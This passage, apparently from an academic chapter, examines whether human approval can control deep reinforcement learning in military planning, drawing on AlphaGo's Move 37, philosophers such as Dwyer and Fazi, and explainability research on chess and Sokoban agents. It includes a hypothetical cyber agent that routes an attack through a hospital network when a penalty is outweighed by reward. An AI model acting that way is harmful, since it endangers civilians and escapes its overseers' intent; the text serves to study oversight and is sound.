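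Commanders have also always relied on lieutenants whose minds they cannot inspect and whose own accounts of their decisions may be incomplete or wrong. Wood makes a similar argument about combat dogs, whose handlers cannot see what is going on in the dogs' minds but can usually predict what they will do. An animal psychologist may know much more than a handler about what drives dogs and still be worse at predicting that handler's dog. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing because there might be food and sniffing because there definitely is, while a stranger would just see a dog sniffing. He concludes that training people and machines together does more for safe use than explanations do.

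This is a good reply to the claim that opacity alone rules out command, but it applies only partly to deep RL. A lieutenant has learned the same doctrine as the commander, fears roughly the same things and can answer a follow-up question. A dog does only a few things, mostly near a handler who understands the harm a bite can do. Users of a planning agent that recommends a week of operations have much less basis for anticipating its output, and they may see its strangest proposals too rarely to get used to them.

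### Move 37

The best-known case of an unexpected machine action comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo combined tree search with neural networks, which its developers trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning as the program played itself. It won the first game. In the second, on 10 March, both sides used up their two hours and went into overtime, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

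On the game's 37th move, AlphaGo, playing black, made a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. This means placing a stone diagonally next to an opposing stone to press it towards the side of the board. Players often do this to a stone on the third line, but AlphaGo did it to one on the fourth, which normally lets the opponent take too much territory along the edge.

One commentator called AlphaGo's move "totally unthinkable". Fan Hui, the European champion, was a judge and had lost to AlphaGo 5–0 the previous October. He said afterwards that humans never play such a move because it is bad, but added, "we don't know why", which left the human rule about as unexplained as AlphaGo's choice to break it. About ten seconds after the move, Fan Hui began to see how the stone worked with the others, and he later compared the result to a network in which everything was linked. Lee said he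 had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

AlphaGo won the game and later the match, 4–1. Later commentators treated Move 37 as the decisive moment, although some observers thought the position stayed balanced long after it.

Fan Hui says in an account published by Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a player would choose the move. The program could make this estimate because it had learned from human games which moves people tend to play. The figure measures how surprising the move was to anyone who expected AlphaGo to play like a person, not how good the move was or how hard it was to explain. Google gives the same figure for a human move, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which was the only game he won.

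For the commentators, Move 37 was unpredictable, its reasons were opaque at first, and its consequences were unforeseeable. An engineer could probably have predicted it by running a second copy of AlphaGo on the same position. It is harder to say whether the move's basis was incommensurable. Fan Hui could soon describe in ordinary Go terms what the stone achieved, which suggests that it was not. But he was explaining why the move was good, which may not be how the network arrived at it.

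DeepMind's co-founder, Demis Hassabis, still regards the move as a turning point. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that it signalled that the techniques were ready for real scientific problems. Such surprises are easier to handle in science than in war, because a researcher can usually test a strange suggestion before relying on it and a commander often cannot.

### Unpredictable brilliance

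The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, says AlphaGo showed "unpredictable brilliance", the ability to find a decisive action that experts would not have chosen and would probably have rejected if a machine had recommended it. He expects the same of military planning software. He thinks these unexpected actions would give the greatest advantage, since the software's other recommendations would mostly confirm or slightly improve on what a commander would do anyway.

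He finds similar surprises in other systems. OpenAI Five, a deep RL system for the team video game Dota 2, attacked with unusual aggression. The deep RL agent that won the AlphaDogfight Trials tended to shoot at aircraft flying straight towards it, which air forces forbid in training because the pilots might collide. Libratus, a poker program that did not use deep RL, made bets that good players consider poor.

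An action can surprise experts and still have a simple explanation, as some of these do. A simulated pilot has no life to lose. AlphaGo was trained only to win, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a large one, while people tend to treat a big lead as a sign of safety.

In Simpson's military example, software recommends sending a main battle tank into a part of town where soldiers on foot would normally go. Tanks are vulnerable there because infantry can get close to them, and Simpson blames a significant share of Russia's casualties in the first year of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine on poor decisions about where to send armoured vehicles. But the software may have estimated that there are almost certainly no enemy infantry nearby, and that a tank's speed and firepower would drive the enemy from unfinished positions on the far side of town that block a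 crucial bridge. The commander who receives the recommendation may never see these estimates.

The commander can follow a plan that looks wrong, and risk both the mission and the crew. Or she can trust her own judgement, which she could defend by any accepted military standard, and perhaps give up a decisive advantage. An unusual plan also tends to shift danger from some soldiers to others, who may not know it. Simpson argues that the commander cannot know beforehand whether the machine's plan is more or less risky than the plans officers would choose. She cannot find out afterwards either, because her forces carry out only one plan and cannot refight the battle for the bridge with another, the way Go players can replay a game with a different 37th move.

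Simpson accepts that it helps if the commander has trained with the system and knows its record, but he doubts that this removes the choice, because exercises do not include the real enemy, who will keep adapting. The overall record can also be a poor guide to how good the system's surprising plans are. Suppose a planner makes 1,000 recommendations in exercises, of which 950 are good and 40 surprise the staff. The planner is right 95% of the time whether all 40 surprises are good or all 40 are bad, along with ten of the ordinary plans. A commander considering a surprising plan needs the success rate for surprising plans, which may be based on only those 40 cases against a practice opponent.

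Dwyer asks whether anyone should ever take an action that they cannot understand at the time. Simpson answers that a commander can have a duty to do so if her military knows that the system's plans achieve its objectives better and at less risk to its own people and to civilians. He adds that much of the responsibility would then move to whoever authorised the system. But it is hard to see how a military could know this about the surprising plans, so the two positions are closer than they look.

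Still, "unknowable" is too strong for the tank plan. The hidden reason is an ordinary military judgement about where the enemy is and what a tank can do. If the software displayed that judgement, the commander could send a drone to look for infantry. Because she does not have it, and may not have time to check it, she would face the same dilemma even if every one of the machine's reasons could be translated perfectly.

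### Which claims a case against the human loop needs

Unpredictability matters least to a human in the loop, who sees the proposed action before the system carries it out and so does not have to predict the action itself. It matters more to a human on the loop, who has to be ready to stop an action that has not happened yet, and most to the people who deploy a system with a human off the loop. The problem also arises when a person approves only a goal and leaves the steps to the machine, as a pilot might with an uncrewed wingman.

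Opacity alone does not prevent human oversight either, because an officer who knows what an action will do can judge it without knowing why the software chose it. Wood makes a similar point about the agents in DARPA's air combat programme. He considers them almost certainly opaque in some of their decisions, but thinks a fight between jets leaves much less room for hitting the wrong target.

Unforeseeable consequences are not enough either, since commanders regularly approve plans with uncertain results, based on reasons that their staff can give and defend. War is uncertain with or without AI. Kwik and Van Engers, who write mainly about physical weapons, list features that make an environment hard for a machine: the machine observes only part of it, the same action can have different results, other agents act in it, and it changes while the machine is still computing. Go has an opponent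 but none of the other difficulties, so even Move 37 was easier to judge than most military plans.

Approval loses most of its value when a system is opaque and the consequences of its action are also unforeseeable. The overseer cannot tell what the action will do or why the system prefers it, so she can rely only on the system's general record. Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) raises a legal question that depends on the same distinction, which is whether an AI process can count as discriminating, meaning that it separates military targets from civilians, if nobody can explain its outcome. An opaque process might qualify if it reliably struck only military targets, but it would be hard to argue that it qualified if nobody could foresee what it would strike.

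This combination supports the limited conclusion that approval adds little for a particular system, with particular people, in the time they have. Better tools, slower decisions or a more experienced overseer might change that. Dwyer draws the stronger conclusion that a human in the loop cannot restore authority over deep RL. This requires incommensurability, the only one of the four claims that more time and computation could not overcome, and neither Move 37 nor the tank establishes it. It also requires that a plan's consequences stay hard to foresee, because an officer who can foresee them can refuse the plan without knowing why the system produced it.

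## The argument that human authority cannot be reasserted over the output

Dwyer expects armed forces to keep putting people in the loop, but he criticizes what they hope to gain by it. In his chapter for Cristiano and colleagues, he describes the human in the loop as someone whom institutions bring in from outside the machine, once it has produced an output, to "reassert authority and control". He argues that deep RL leaves nobody able to do that.

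The chapter moves quickly between computer science and French philosophy, and Dwyer does not set his argument out in steps. As a list of premises, it runs roughly like this:

| No. | Premise | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control through the loop assumes a rational human who stands outside the machine and uses it as a knowable tool | Conceptual, plus a factual claim about what armed forces assume |
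| 2 | Deep RL forms its own basis for choosing, by approximation and optimisation | Technical and factual |
| 3 | That basis has no adequate translation into social norms | Conceptual as Dwyer argues it, though researchers can test whether a translation is good enough for a particular job |
| 4 | So the human cannot recapture the output and reassert control | An inference from the premises above |
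| 5 | Repeated reliance changes what an organisation counts as competent or normal, even where people can refuse each output | An empirical prediction |

Dwyer calls the chapter a "speculative exercise". He describes no organisation in which the changes he predicts have happened. His two cases, wargaming and offensive cyber operations, resemble thought experiments based on early prototypes.

### A person outside the machine

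People usually think of a weapon as a tool. A soldier who fires a rifle decides what to shoot at and takes the blame for a bad shot. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), calls this the instrumentalist view and finds that it underlies most discussion of autonomous weapons. Dwyer thinks it suited older technology better, including nuclear weapons. Their effects are roughly the same each time, so a person who orders a launch knows fairly well what the weapon will do.

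The political geographer Louise Amoore argues in *Cloud Ethics* (2020) that no accountable person stands outside an algorithm. An algorithm that learns from data depends on the people whose behaviour produced the data, the engineers who set it up and the users who reacted to its earlier outputs. The people who judge it are often among them, and may have learned from it what to look for. One of her examples is a surgical robot whose software draws on records of many past operations. Jeffery (2021), reviewing the book, explains that Amoore regards surgeon and robot as acting together, so neither alone can be accountable if an operation goes wrong. *Louise Amoore, 'Cloud Ethics'*, a review in Theory, Culture & Society, raises the same question of accountability about an algorithm-generated drone strike that kills civilians.

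Dwyer combines this with an idea from the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, for whom a system has cognition if it interprets signs and makes a choice, whether or not it is conscious. People and machines that do this together form a "cognitive assemblage", in which each one's choices affect the others'. Schwarz cites Hayles's example of digital assistants, which take over some of their users' remembering and navigating and make the users behave more alike. In a headquarters, software might choose which ten targets an officer sees out of 500, and developers might use her choices to train the next version. It is then hard to say how far she controls the software, because it supplied much of what she bases her decision on.

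But influence is a matter of degree. A judge belongs to the legal system that trained her and can still acquit the person it has put on trial. An officer can likewise refuse one target from within the system, but she needs some information that the software did not supply, such as a recent photograph or a call to a nearby unit. Dwyer could reply that officers will have less and less of this information, since the same planning software may supply both the plan and the picture of the battlefield. That is a good reason to keep separate sources of information, but it doesn't show that nobody can check the machine.

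Defenders of human oversight also don't have to assume the overseer is perfectly rational, although some military doctrine seems to. An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2026) argues that the American military's model of human decision-making in AI-enabled war rests on unrealistic assumptions about how people will think and work with advanced AI. Dwyer is probably right about much official language. Someone can accept that and still think a fallible officer with partial information is worth having in the loop.

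Amoore's view also leaves it unclear how much accountability remains. In a forum on her book *Cloud Ethics*, which Dwyer and O'Grady introduced under the same title, Emily Gilbert asked whether the approach avoids holding algorithms to account for their effects. Amoore answered that she wants to multiply the places where people can demand an account, and that an algorithm can give a partial account of the conditions it came from, though never a full one. Dwyer similarly says that people remain responsible but share that responsibility with computation. Neither Amoore nor Dwyer explains how a court martial would handle responsibility shared with a machine.

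### Norms and prices

Dwyer's claim that deep RL forms its own basis for choosing is hard to dispute if it means only that nobody wrote the network's weights. People do write the reward, and he considers whether it might include social norms. He answers that the network still has to learn for itself how to reach the goal, and that nothing in it recognises an action as unethical. Its choices may often match what people think is right, but only because such choices scored well in training.

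Suppose developers train a cyber agent to reach a military server, for a reward of 60. A route through a hospital's network always works. Another route avoids the hospital but works only one time in six, so it is worth 10 on average, and the agent goes through the hospital. If the developers notice and subtract 40 for touching a hospital machine, the hospital route is still worth 20, and the agent still takes it. A penalty of 55 would reduce its value to 5, and the agent would switch routes. But if somebody later raised the reward to 100 and retrained the agent, the hospital route would be worth 45 and the other about 17, and the agent would go back to the hospital. The developers may have meant "never attack a hospital", but they only gave the agent a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

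Engineers could instead remove hospital machines from the actions available to the agent. That would make the ban absolute, as long as the software can recognise a hospital machine. This is a good answer to this example, but it works only for harms that somebody anticipated.

Dwyer has a deeper reason, taken from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for doubting that anyone could write the missing norms into the reward. Levinas held that ethics begins in a person's relation to someone else, before anyone has put a rule into words. He used "face" to mean whatever in the other person makes an ethical claim on us, not a physical face, so a wounded enemy calling out from behind a wall would have one. Rules about the treatment of the wounded come later and are attempts to express a duty that already exists. Developers can turn such rules into penalties, but an agent that optimises a score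 has no relation to the person the rules protect.

If only people can respond to a face, that seems to be a reason to keep a person in the decision rather than an argument against it. Schwarz, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Leveringhaus, points out that a soldier, unlike software, can pity or forgive an enemy, and she concludes that moral agency must fall fully to the human.

Dwyer might reply that an officer in the loop never meets the enemy either. She sees a score, a route or a plan in which software has already turned people into data. He also worries that a humanlike interface will lead her to trust the machine roughly as she would a person. Much of this also applies to an artillery officer with a map. Levinas may give good reasons to worry about killing at a distance, but they are not specific to deep RL, and they don't show that the officer cannot stop an attack.

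### Whether the machine's basis translates

Dwyer's conclusion depends most on a premise from the philosopher Beatrice Fazi. *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2020) compares how people and neural networks recognise a handwritten zero. A person might describe it as an upright oval. The network receives a grid of numbers representing the darkness of each pixel and, after thousands of examples, develops its own features for recognising a zero. Fazi says that no human would or could have devised these features. She argues that sharing an abstraction requires some common experience, and that people and computers have none. She concludes that their ways of abstracting are "incommensurable", meaning that no common standard measures both.

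The network in this example learned from labelled images, with no reward. If Fazi is right, the difficulty comes from neural networks learning their own features, so it affects image recognition as well as deep RL. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, she makes the related claim that language models create an internal representational reality of their own. Deep RL systems can also be independent of people in a further way. AlphaGo Zero, the main example in her 2020 article, generated its own training games, so people supplied neither the features nor the examples.

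"Incommensurable" is a weaker word than it sounds. Greek mathematicians used it for two lengths when no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The side and diagonal of a square are such a pair. If the side is 1 metre, the diagonal is √2 metres. A carpenter can still cut a piece of wood to that diagonal, to the nearest millimetre, by measuring 1.414 metres, and can get closer if the job requires it.

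The philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend brought the word "incommensurable" into the philosophy of science in 1962 to describe successive scientific theories whose concepts do not match. Critics accused them of making science irrational. Both replied that comparing such theories is harder than people had assumed, but possible. Fazi accepts this and takes from Kuhn a distinction between translation and interpretation. A patient speaker can make a term intelligible even if it has no equivalent in the listener's language and so cannot be translated. HfG Karlsruhe's *Arity and Abstraction* gives the example of "umami", a taste that may only be translatable by analogy, and argues that mismatched vocabularies alone are no reason for relativism. The claim that two kinds of thinking are incommensurable is much stronger than the claim that two vocabularies do not match.

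An officer who has to approve a plan needs to know things such as whether it depends on a bridge staying intact, and what happens to the nearby town if the bridge doesn't. She doesn't need to know the network's features. An account of a few sentences could tell her enough while leaving out almost everything the network computed. "Not fully translatable" therefore does not entail "not translatable enough", and Dwyer gives little argument for the inference.

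Dwyer could reply that a network compresses many considerations into one output, which Amoore calls an "aperture", an opening that is also a narrowing. A truthful description of a few of those considerations may still omit the one that mattered. Suppose an officer learns that a plan avoids the northern road because of enemy mines. That might be correct, but it would not warn her that most of the plan's high value came from a flaw in the simulator that lets tanks cross a marsh without slowing down. Judging how often this happens, and whether researchers can detect it, requires evidence about explaining trained agents to their overseers, and Dwyer uses little of it.

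Dwyer, who draws on Fazi's article, writes that "there is no adequate translation available", but Fazi is less definite. Early in the article she writes that "at present" people have no adequate representations of some computational procedures, which leaves room for progress. By the end she suggests that there may be nothing to translate, because a human representation never existed. But she presents this as a risk, and leaves the question of what a successful explanation would be to future research.

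Human institutions are opaque too. A general who receives a plan from a staff of 200 cannot trace why each officer supported it. Amoore starts from this point, and *Algorithms and ethics* (Coyne, 2021) quotes her on the "opacity, partiality, and illegibility of all forms of giving an account", whether human or algorithmic. If an incomplete account ruled out authority over a machine, it should also rule out authority over a staff.

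A staff officer, like a lieutenant, can at least answer questions and lose his job. But institutional opacity can also make the machine's opacity worse. DiNapoli cites Ashley Deeks's *The Double Black Box* (2025), which deals with the combination of government secrecy and AI systems that are already hard to understand. Under that secrecy, an outside expert who might have found a fault may never see the system.

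### A veto needs no explanation

A human can reassert control over the output by rejecting it, so the claim that this is impossible is false if taken literally. A commander who knows nothing about how a cyber agent works can still stop an attack it proposes because a ceasefire began that morning, or because she has a bad feeling about it. Dwyer concedes near the end of his chapter that people may still be able to say "no" to a particular cyber-attack or to a plan from a wargame.

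Dwyer must therefore mean something more by control, presumably the ability to let good outputs through and stop bad ones. Suppose an agent proposes 100 operations, of which ten would do serious unintended harm. An officer who refuses 30 at random will, on average, stop three of the harmful ones and 27 of the others, and seven harmful operations will go ahead. To do better, she needs a sign that tends to accompany harm. That sign might come from the agent's reasons or from a fact about the target that is unrelated to them. So for Dwyer's conclusion to follow, the agent's reasons must be untranslatable, and whatever else the officer can find out must also be too little to separate good operations from bad ones.

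Offensive cyber operations probably come closest to meeting that condition. An agent inside a foreign network may choose each step based on what it found in the last one, so most of the steps have not been chosen when an officer approves the operation. The officer could insist on approving each step, but she might not know what the targeted machines are for or who owns them.

Dwyer notes that an adversary could also interfere by making changes to an agent's environment that are too subtle for people to perceive but large enough to alter what the agent does. He also worries that several armed forces' systems could react to one another and cause escalation that no side intended. These are strong reasons to doubt the value of the officer's approval, but they concern speed, missing facts and hostile interference. Most of them would remain even if engineers could put all the agent's reasons into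 plain English.

The veto is much stronger in wargaming. Nobody has to act on the result that day, and a general who dislikes a plan can reject it, ask for a different reward and have her staff run the game again. If the lack of a translation prevented people from reasserting authority, it should do so here too, but it is hard to see how it does. Dwyer's worry about wargames is their effect over a longer period.

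### How advice can change an army

A hypothetical army runs its plans through a deep RL wargame for ten years. In the simulator, small units that attack early tend to score better than units that hold back a reserve. Staff officers treat each result as advice and reject many of them. But the plans that score well get more attention, instructors start to teach them, and the procurement office buys equipment that suits them. By the tenth year, officers have to justify keeping a large reserve but not attacking early, even though nobody ever lost the power to reject a result.

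Dwyer expects such changes to be imperceptible from one case to the next. He thinks they could embolden some strategic actions, and that armed forces might come to judge conduct in war by how well it optimises something. In the *Cloud Ethics* forum he had already pressed Amoore on how a statistical norm (what a system calculates to be usual) becomes a moral norm (what people think they ought to do). This could plausibly happen through years of routine use inside an organisation.

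This prediction could be correct even if every reason translated perfectly and every veto worked. It could also be correct for software far simpler than deep RL, or for no software at all. For example, American commanders in Vietnam came to measure progress by the number of enemy dead, a measure everyone could easily understand.

Much of the recent commentary that supports the prediction concerns other kinds of AI. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to American targeting in the war with Iran, but that AI "has redefined how human judgment functions". *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes concern that humans have a shrinking role in using loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike. These generally rely on computer vision, not deep RL. A human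 usually approves their strikes, although according to reports from Ukraine, some strike without human approval in the final stage.

These are informed judgements more than measurements. A better test would be to give officers the same planning problem before their army adopts a tool and again some years later, and ask them each time which plans they consider competent. It would also need a similar army without the tool for comparison, since ideas about good planning change for other reasons too.

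The War Room article suggests that when people feel discomfort because their actions do not fit their beliefs, they may cope with it honestly at first and dishonestly later, sometimes so gradually that the change is hard to notice. An officer who believes she is in charge, but who regularly approves plans she cannot check, might at first admit the problem to her superiors. After a few hundred approvals, she might find it easier to decide that checking was never her job.

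A change in norms can also be an improvement. Professional Go players adopted moves they had once considered bad after studying AlphaGo and its successors, and few regret it. But the programs' reward measured winning, which is what Go players want, and players can find out within an afternoon whether a new move works. A wargame's reward covers only part of what an army should care about, and decades may pass before the army fights the kind of war that would test its new habits. Its officers could be learning from a flaw in the simulator all that time.

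If Dwyer is right about this, an inspector who examined each decision in the ten-year example would find that a person had the power to refuse it, and might find good reasons for most of the approvals. The change would appear only in a comparison across years, perhaps in which plans the staff college failed or which officers the army promoted. Dwyer recommends considering whether systems like these belong in conflict at all.

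### Related arguments from Schwarz and Maoz

Schwarz reaches a similar conclusion with less philosophy about translation. She thinks people can take moral responsibility for a lethal act only if they see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely outcome, and make the decision themselves. AI-enabled weapons make these conditions hard to meet. People interacting with computers tend to rely on quick, automatic reasoning, which fills gaps with a familiar story and ignores missing evidence. Operators also need an accurate mental model of the situation to intervene sensibly, and frequent software updates can make that model out of date. The machine may also be too fast for them.

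She illustrates the last two problems together with the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-frequency trading algorithms wiped about 600 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes. Investigators took years to work out what had happened. The crash predated the rise of deep RL, and the American targeting projects she discusses, Project Maven and ATLAS, use machine learning to recognise objects in images. She does mention AlphaGo, but little of her argument depends on how a system learned.

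Her argument therefore applies more widely than Dwyer's and is easier to test. An experimenter can measure whether operators ignore contrary evidence, or how long they need to understand an update. Her argument also leaves more room for remedies. Schwarz allows that training and long experience with a particular system might overcome some of the cognitive limits, though she doubts that operators will get that experience if the system keeps changing. She also fears that they will lose the skill of making moral decisions if machines do most of the work, which is close to Dwyer's prediction about norms. But while Dwyer advocates "the death of the loop", Schwarz still values meaningful human control as a legal concept, because it can secure a minimum of human involvement against militaries that want more autonomy.

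The neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the opacity of AI systems' intentions. His essay for MIT Technology Review appeared in its Italian edition on 16 April, under a title that calls human intervention in a war based on AI an illusion. His reason is that nobody fully understands how AI works inside.

It is debatable whether a neural network has intentions, but the worry can be stated without assuming that it does. Suppose planning software recommends jamming a radio mast. The officer approves because enemy artillery uses the mast, but the software rated the plan highly because the jamming would also cut off the town's ambulances and tie up enemy troops. She understood the action but did not know which of its effects had led to the high rating. This hidden reason can be stated in a sentence, so the example requires opacity but not incommensurability. In this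 respect, Maoz's position is more hopeful than Dwyer's. He wants researchers to learn to interpret AI systems' intentions, but if Fazi's stronger suggestion were true, there might be nothing for them to interpret.

*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a reply to Maoz on the forum LessWrong, objects that people with ordinary, readable information also fail. In its example, the American strike on the girls' school in Minab, Iran, analysts, lawyers and commanders all approved the target, although anyone could have learned from open satellite images that it was civilian. The reply concludes that militaries should set clear performance standards for the whole process instead of trying to read a machine's intentions.

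The Minab case shows that intelligible information is not enough to make approval a safeguard. It is weaker evidence that overseers can do without knowing a system's reasons, because a satellite photograph could have revealed the school, while the officer in the jamming example could not have learned about the ambulances from any photograph.

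## Whether a trained agent's reasons can be explained to an overseer

Dwyer claims that a network's basis for choosing has no adequate translation. This is partly a prediction that researchers will fail to explain trained agents adequately. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning test this prediction, mostly with agents that play games, by explaining an agent and checking whether the explanation is accurate and whether it helps the person who receives it. Their results since 2025 are better than Dwyer's argument would suggest, although few would help an officer who has ten minutes to approve a plan.

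### Four ways to explain an agent

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most influenced an action. For the Army's simulated commander, it might highlight a crossing point and a group of enemy mortars. The officer would learn that these mattered, but not what the agent expected to happen there, and people tend to invent an explanation for what the map leaves out. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps for deep RL agents and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and unfalsifiable. They tested three types of map on Atari games and recommended using them to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it.

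As a network processes an input, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to predict something people understand, such as whether a king is safe in chess, from the activations alone. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

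*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. This seems to conflict with Fazi's view that sharing an abstraction requires some common experience, unless playing by the same rules on the same board counts as common experience. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) gives her view some support. In a network that plays at grandmaster level, the early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's strength. It is unclear whether that network was trained by reinforcement learning.

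A contrastive explanation, one kind of counterfactual explanation, gives the reason an agent chose one action over another. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes methods that compare the outcomes an agent expects from each action, or estimate the probability that an action will succeed. For the agent that watched an intruder instead of isolating the server, such an explanation could include its estimated 60% chance of tracing the intruder and the threshold, about 44%, below which it would isolate the server. A duty officer who knows that this intruder is unusually careful could then object without understanding the network's weights.

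Researchers can also train a simpler policy, called a surrogate, to imitate the agent. It might be a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions ending in an action. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) built such trees for deep RL agents that play Ms. Pac-Man, and two of the trees scored almost exactly as well as the agents they copied. But the trees are harder to read than they look. The first question in one tree is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, and feature 13 is an unlabeled output of another neural network.

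In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the features are ordinary quantities such as speed and angle. The difficulty there was that a surrogate could match most of the agent's choices without matching its results. One tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of situations but earned only 46% of its return. A logistic regression agreed with the agent in only 73% of situations but earned 198% of its return, so an overseer who studied it would be learning about a policy that performs much better than the agent's.

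Small errors also add up over a long plan. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, fitted a surrogate model that graphs which features of a situation affect which others. In a reduced version of the strategy game MicroRTS, it predicted 86% of a trained agent's actions, against 80% for a decision tree. If its errors were independent, the surrogate would predict ten actions in a row correctly only about 22% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as models of the agent's behaviour that do not recover its internal reasoning.

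### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The most direct test of whether people can learn a machine's own ideas comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) first compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines its search had examined. They then looked for patterns in the network's activations that were stronger throughout the preferred line, and treated each one as a candidate concept without deciding beforehand what it might mean.

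They kept a candidate concept only if they could teach it to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. The weaker version was trained on positions that illustrated the concept, and then had to find AlphaZero's moves in positions it had not seen. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed concepts that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games did, which were 27.1% of those left. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

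Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The player who gained most went from none out of 12 to five, and the one who gained least went from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Performance improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

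In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, provoking Black to advance a pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not moved.

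That explanation uses only ordinary chess terms, and any club player could follow it. It is much harder to say what this puzzle shares with the others that illustrate the same concept. Schut and colleagues' method does not produce a written description of the concept, and they doubt that their own attempts to write one capture it fully. The grandmasters seem to have learned from examples to use a concept that nobody can yet state. This supports Fazi's distinction between translation and interpretation but weakens the claim that people cannot understand the machine.

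The experiment was small, and it had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary AlphaZero positions, so the lessons may only have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The puzzles may also have differed in difficulty. Even if the whole improvement was real, some of the best players in the world still missed more than half of the puzzles after seeing AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones.

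*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes research showing that Go players improved in the years after AlphaGo. An officer has less time to learn, since she may see a planner's best idea only once, on the day she has to approve it.

### Plans inside agents

An overseer may care less about an agent's concepts than about what it will do next. Researchers can now read this directly from some deep RL agents. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent's designers gave it no search program and no model of how its moves would change the board.

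Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square on the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent appeared to abandon a route that met an obstacle. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving.

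To test whether the agent was using these plans, the researchers altered its activations to make it take a long route where it would normally take a short one. Doing this in the network's last layer made the agent take the longer path in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the longer way in 80.6%. Random patterns of the same size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a similar agent in more detail. They found that 59 of the 96 channels in its memory held its planned moves, so they could read the plan without probes. Erasing the contents of those channels cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. They also identified the weights that extend a route from one square to the next. Strengthening those weights enabled an agent trained only on 10-by-10 boards to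 solve a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board. They could not determine what 21 of the channels did.

Nobody wrote the Sokoban agent's planning method, yet researchers can draw its plan as arrows on a map, which is roughly what a staff officer would show a commander. This is strong evidence that humans can understand a deep RL agent's reasons. Buyers could also make an agent's reasons easier to explain by choosing one designed to form explicit plans. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) found that such agents' plans predict their future actions significantly better than other agents' activations predict theirs.

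A network may not carry out a plan that researchers find inside it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. It reports 8,648 puzzles that the network solved in its earlier layers before choosing a different move in its last layers. In almost half of them, the abandoned solution led to checkmate.

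The network usually replaced a sacrifice, a check or a capture with a quieter move. This seems to have come from a learned bias toward safe play, because the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions when the researchers shifted its activations away from that bias. Leela normally adds a search that can correct such mistakes, but the experiment tested the network alone. Still, an engineer who used this network's middle layers to tell a commander which move it would make would have been wrong in thousands of positions.

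Sokoban is also about as easy to explain as a planning problem can be. The agent sees the whole board, nothing happens by chance and there is no opponent. The researchers knew the rules and could guess which concepts to look for. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers an even simpler task, in which an agent works out which of two hidden rules applies, and recommends testing methods on such tasks before applying them to larger agents. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) covers a messier setting, robots whose networks combine vision, language and movement, and looks for the internal cause of failures such as a gripper closing short of a bowl. Such a failure is still much easier to diagnose than a bad campaign plan, and it is unclear whether reinforcement learning produced those robots' policies.

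### Whether explanations help the people who get them

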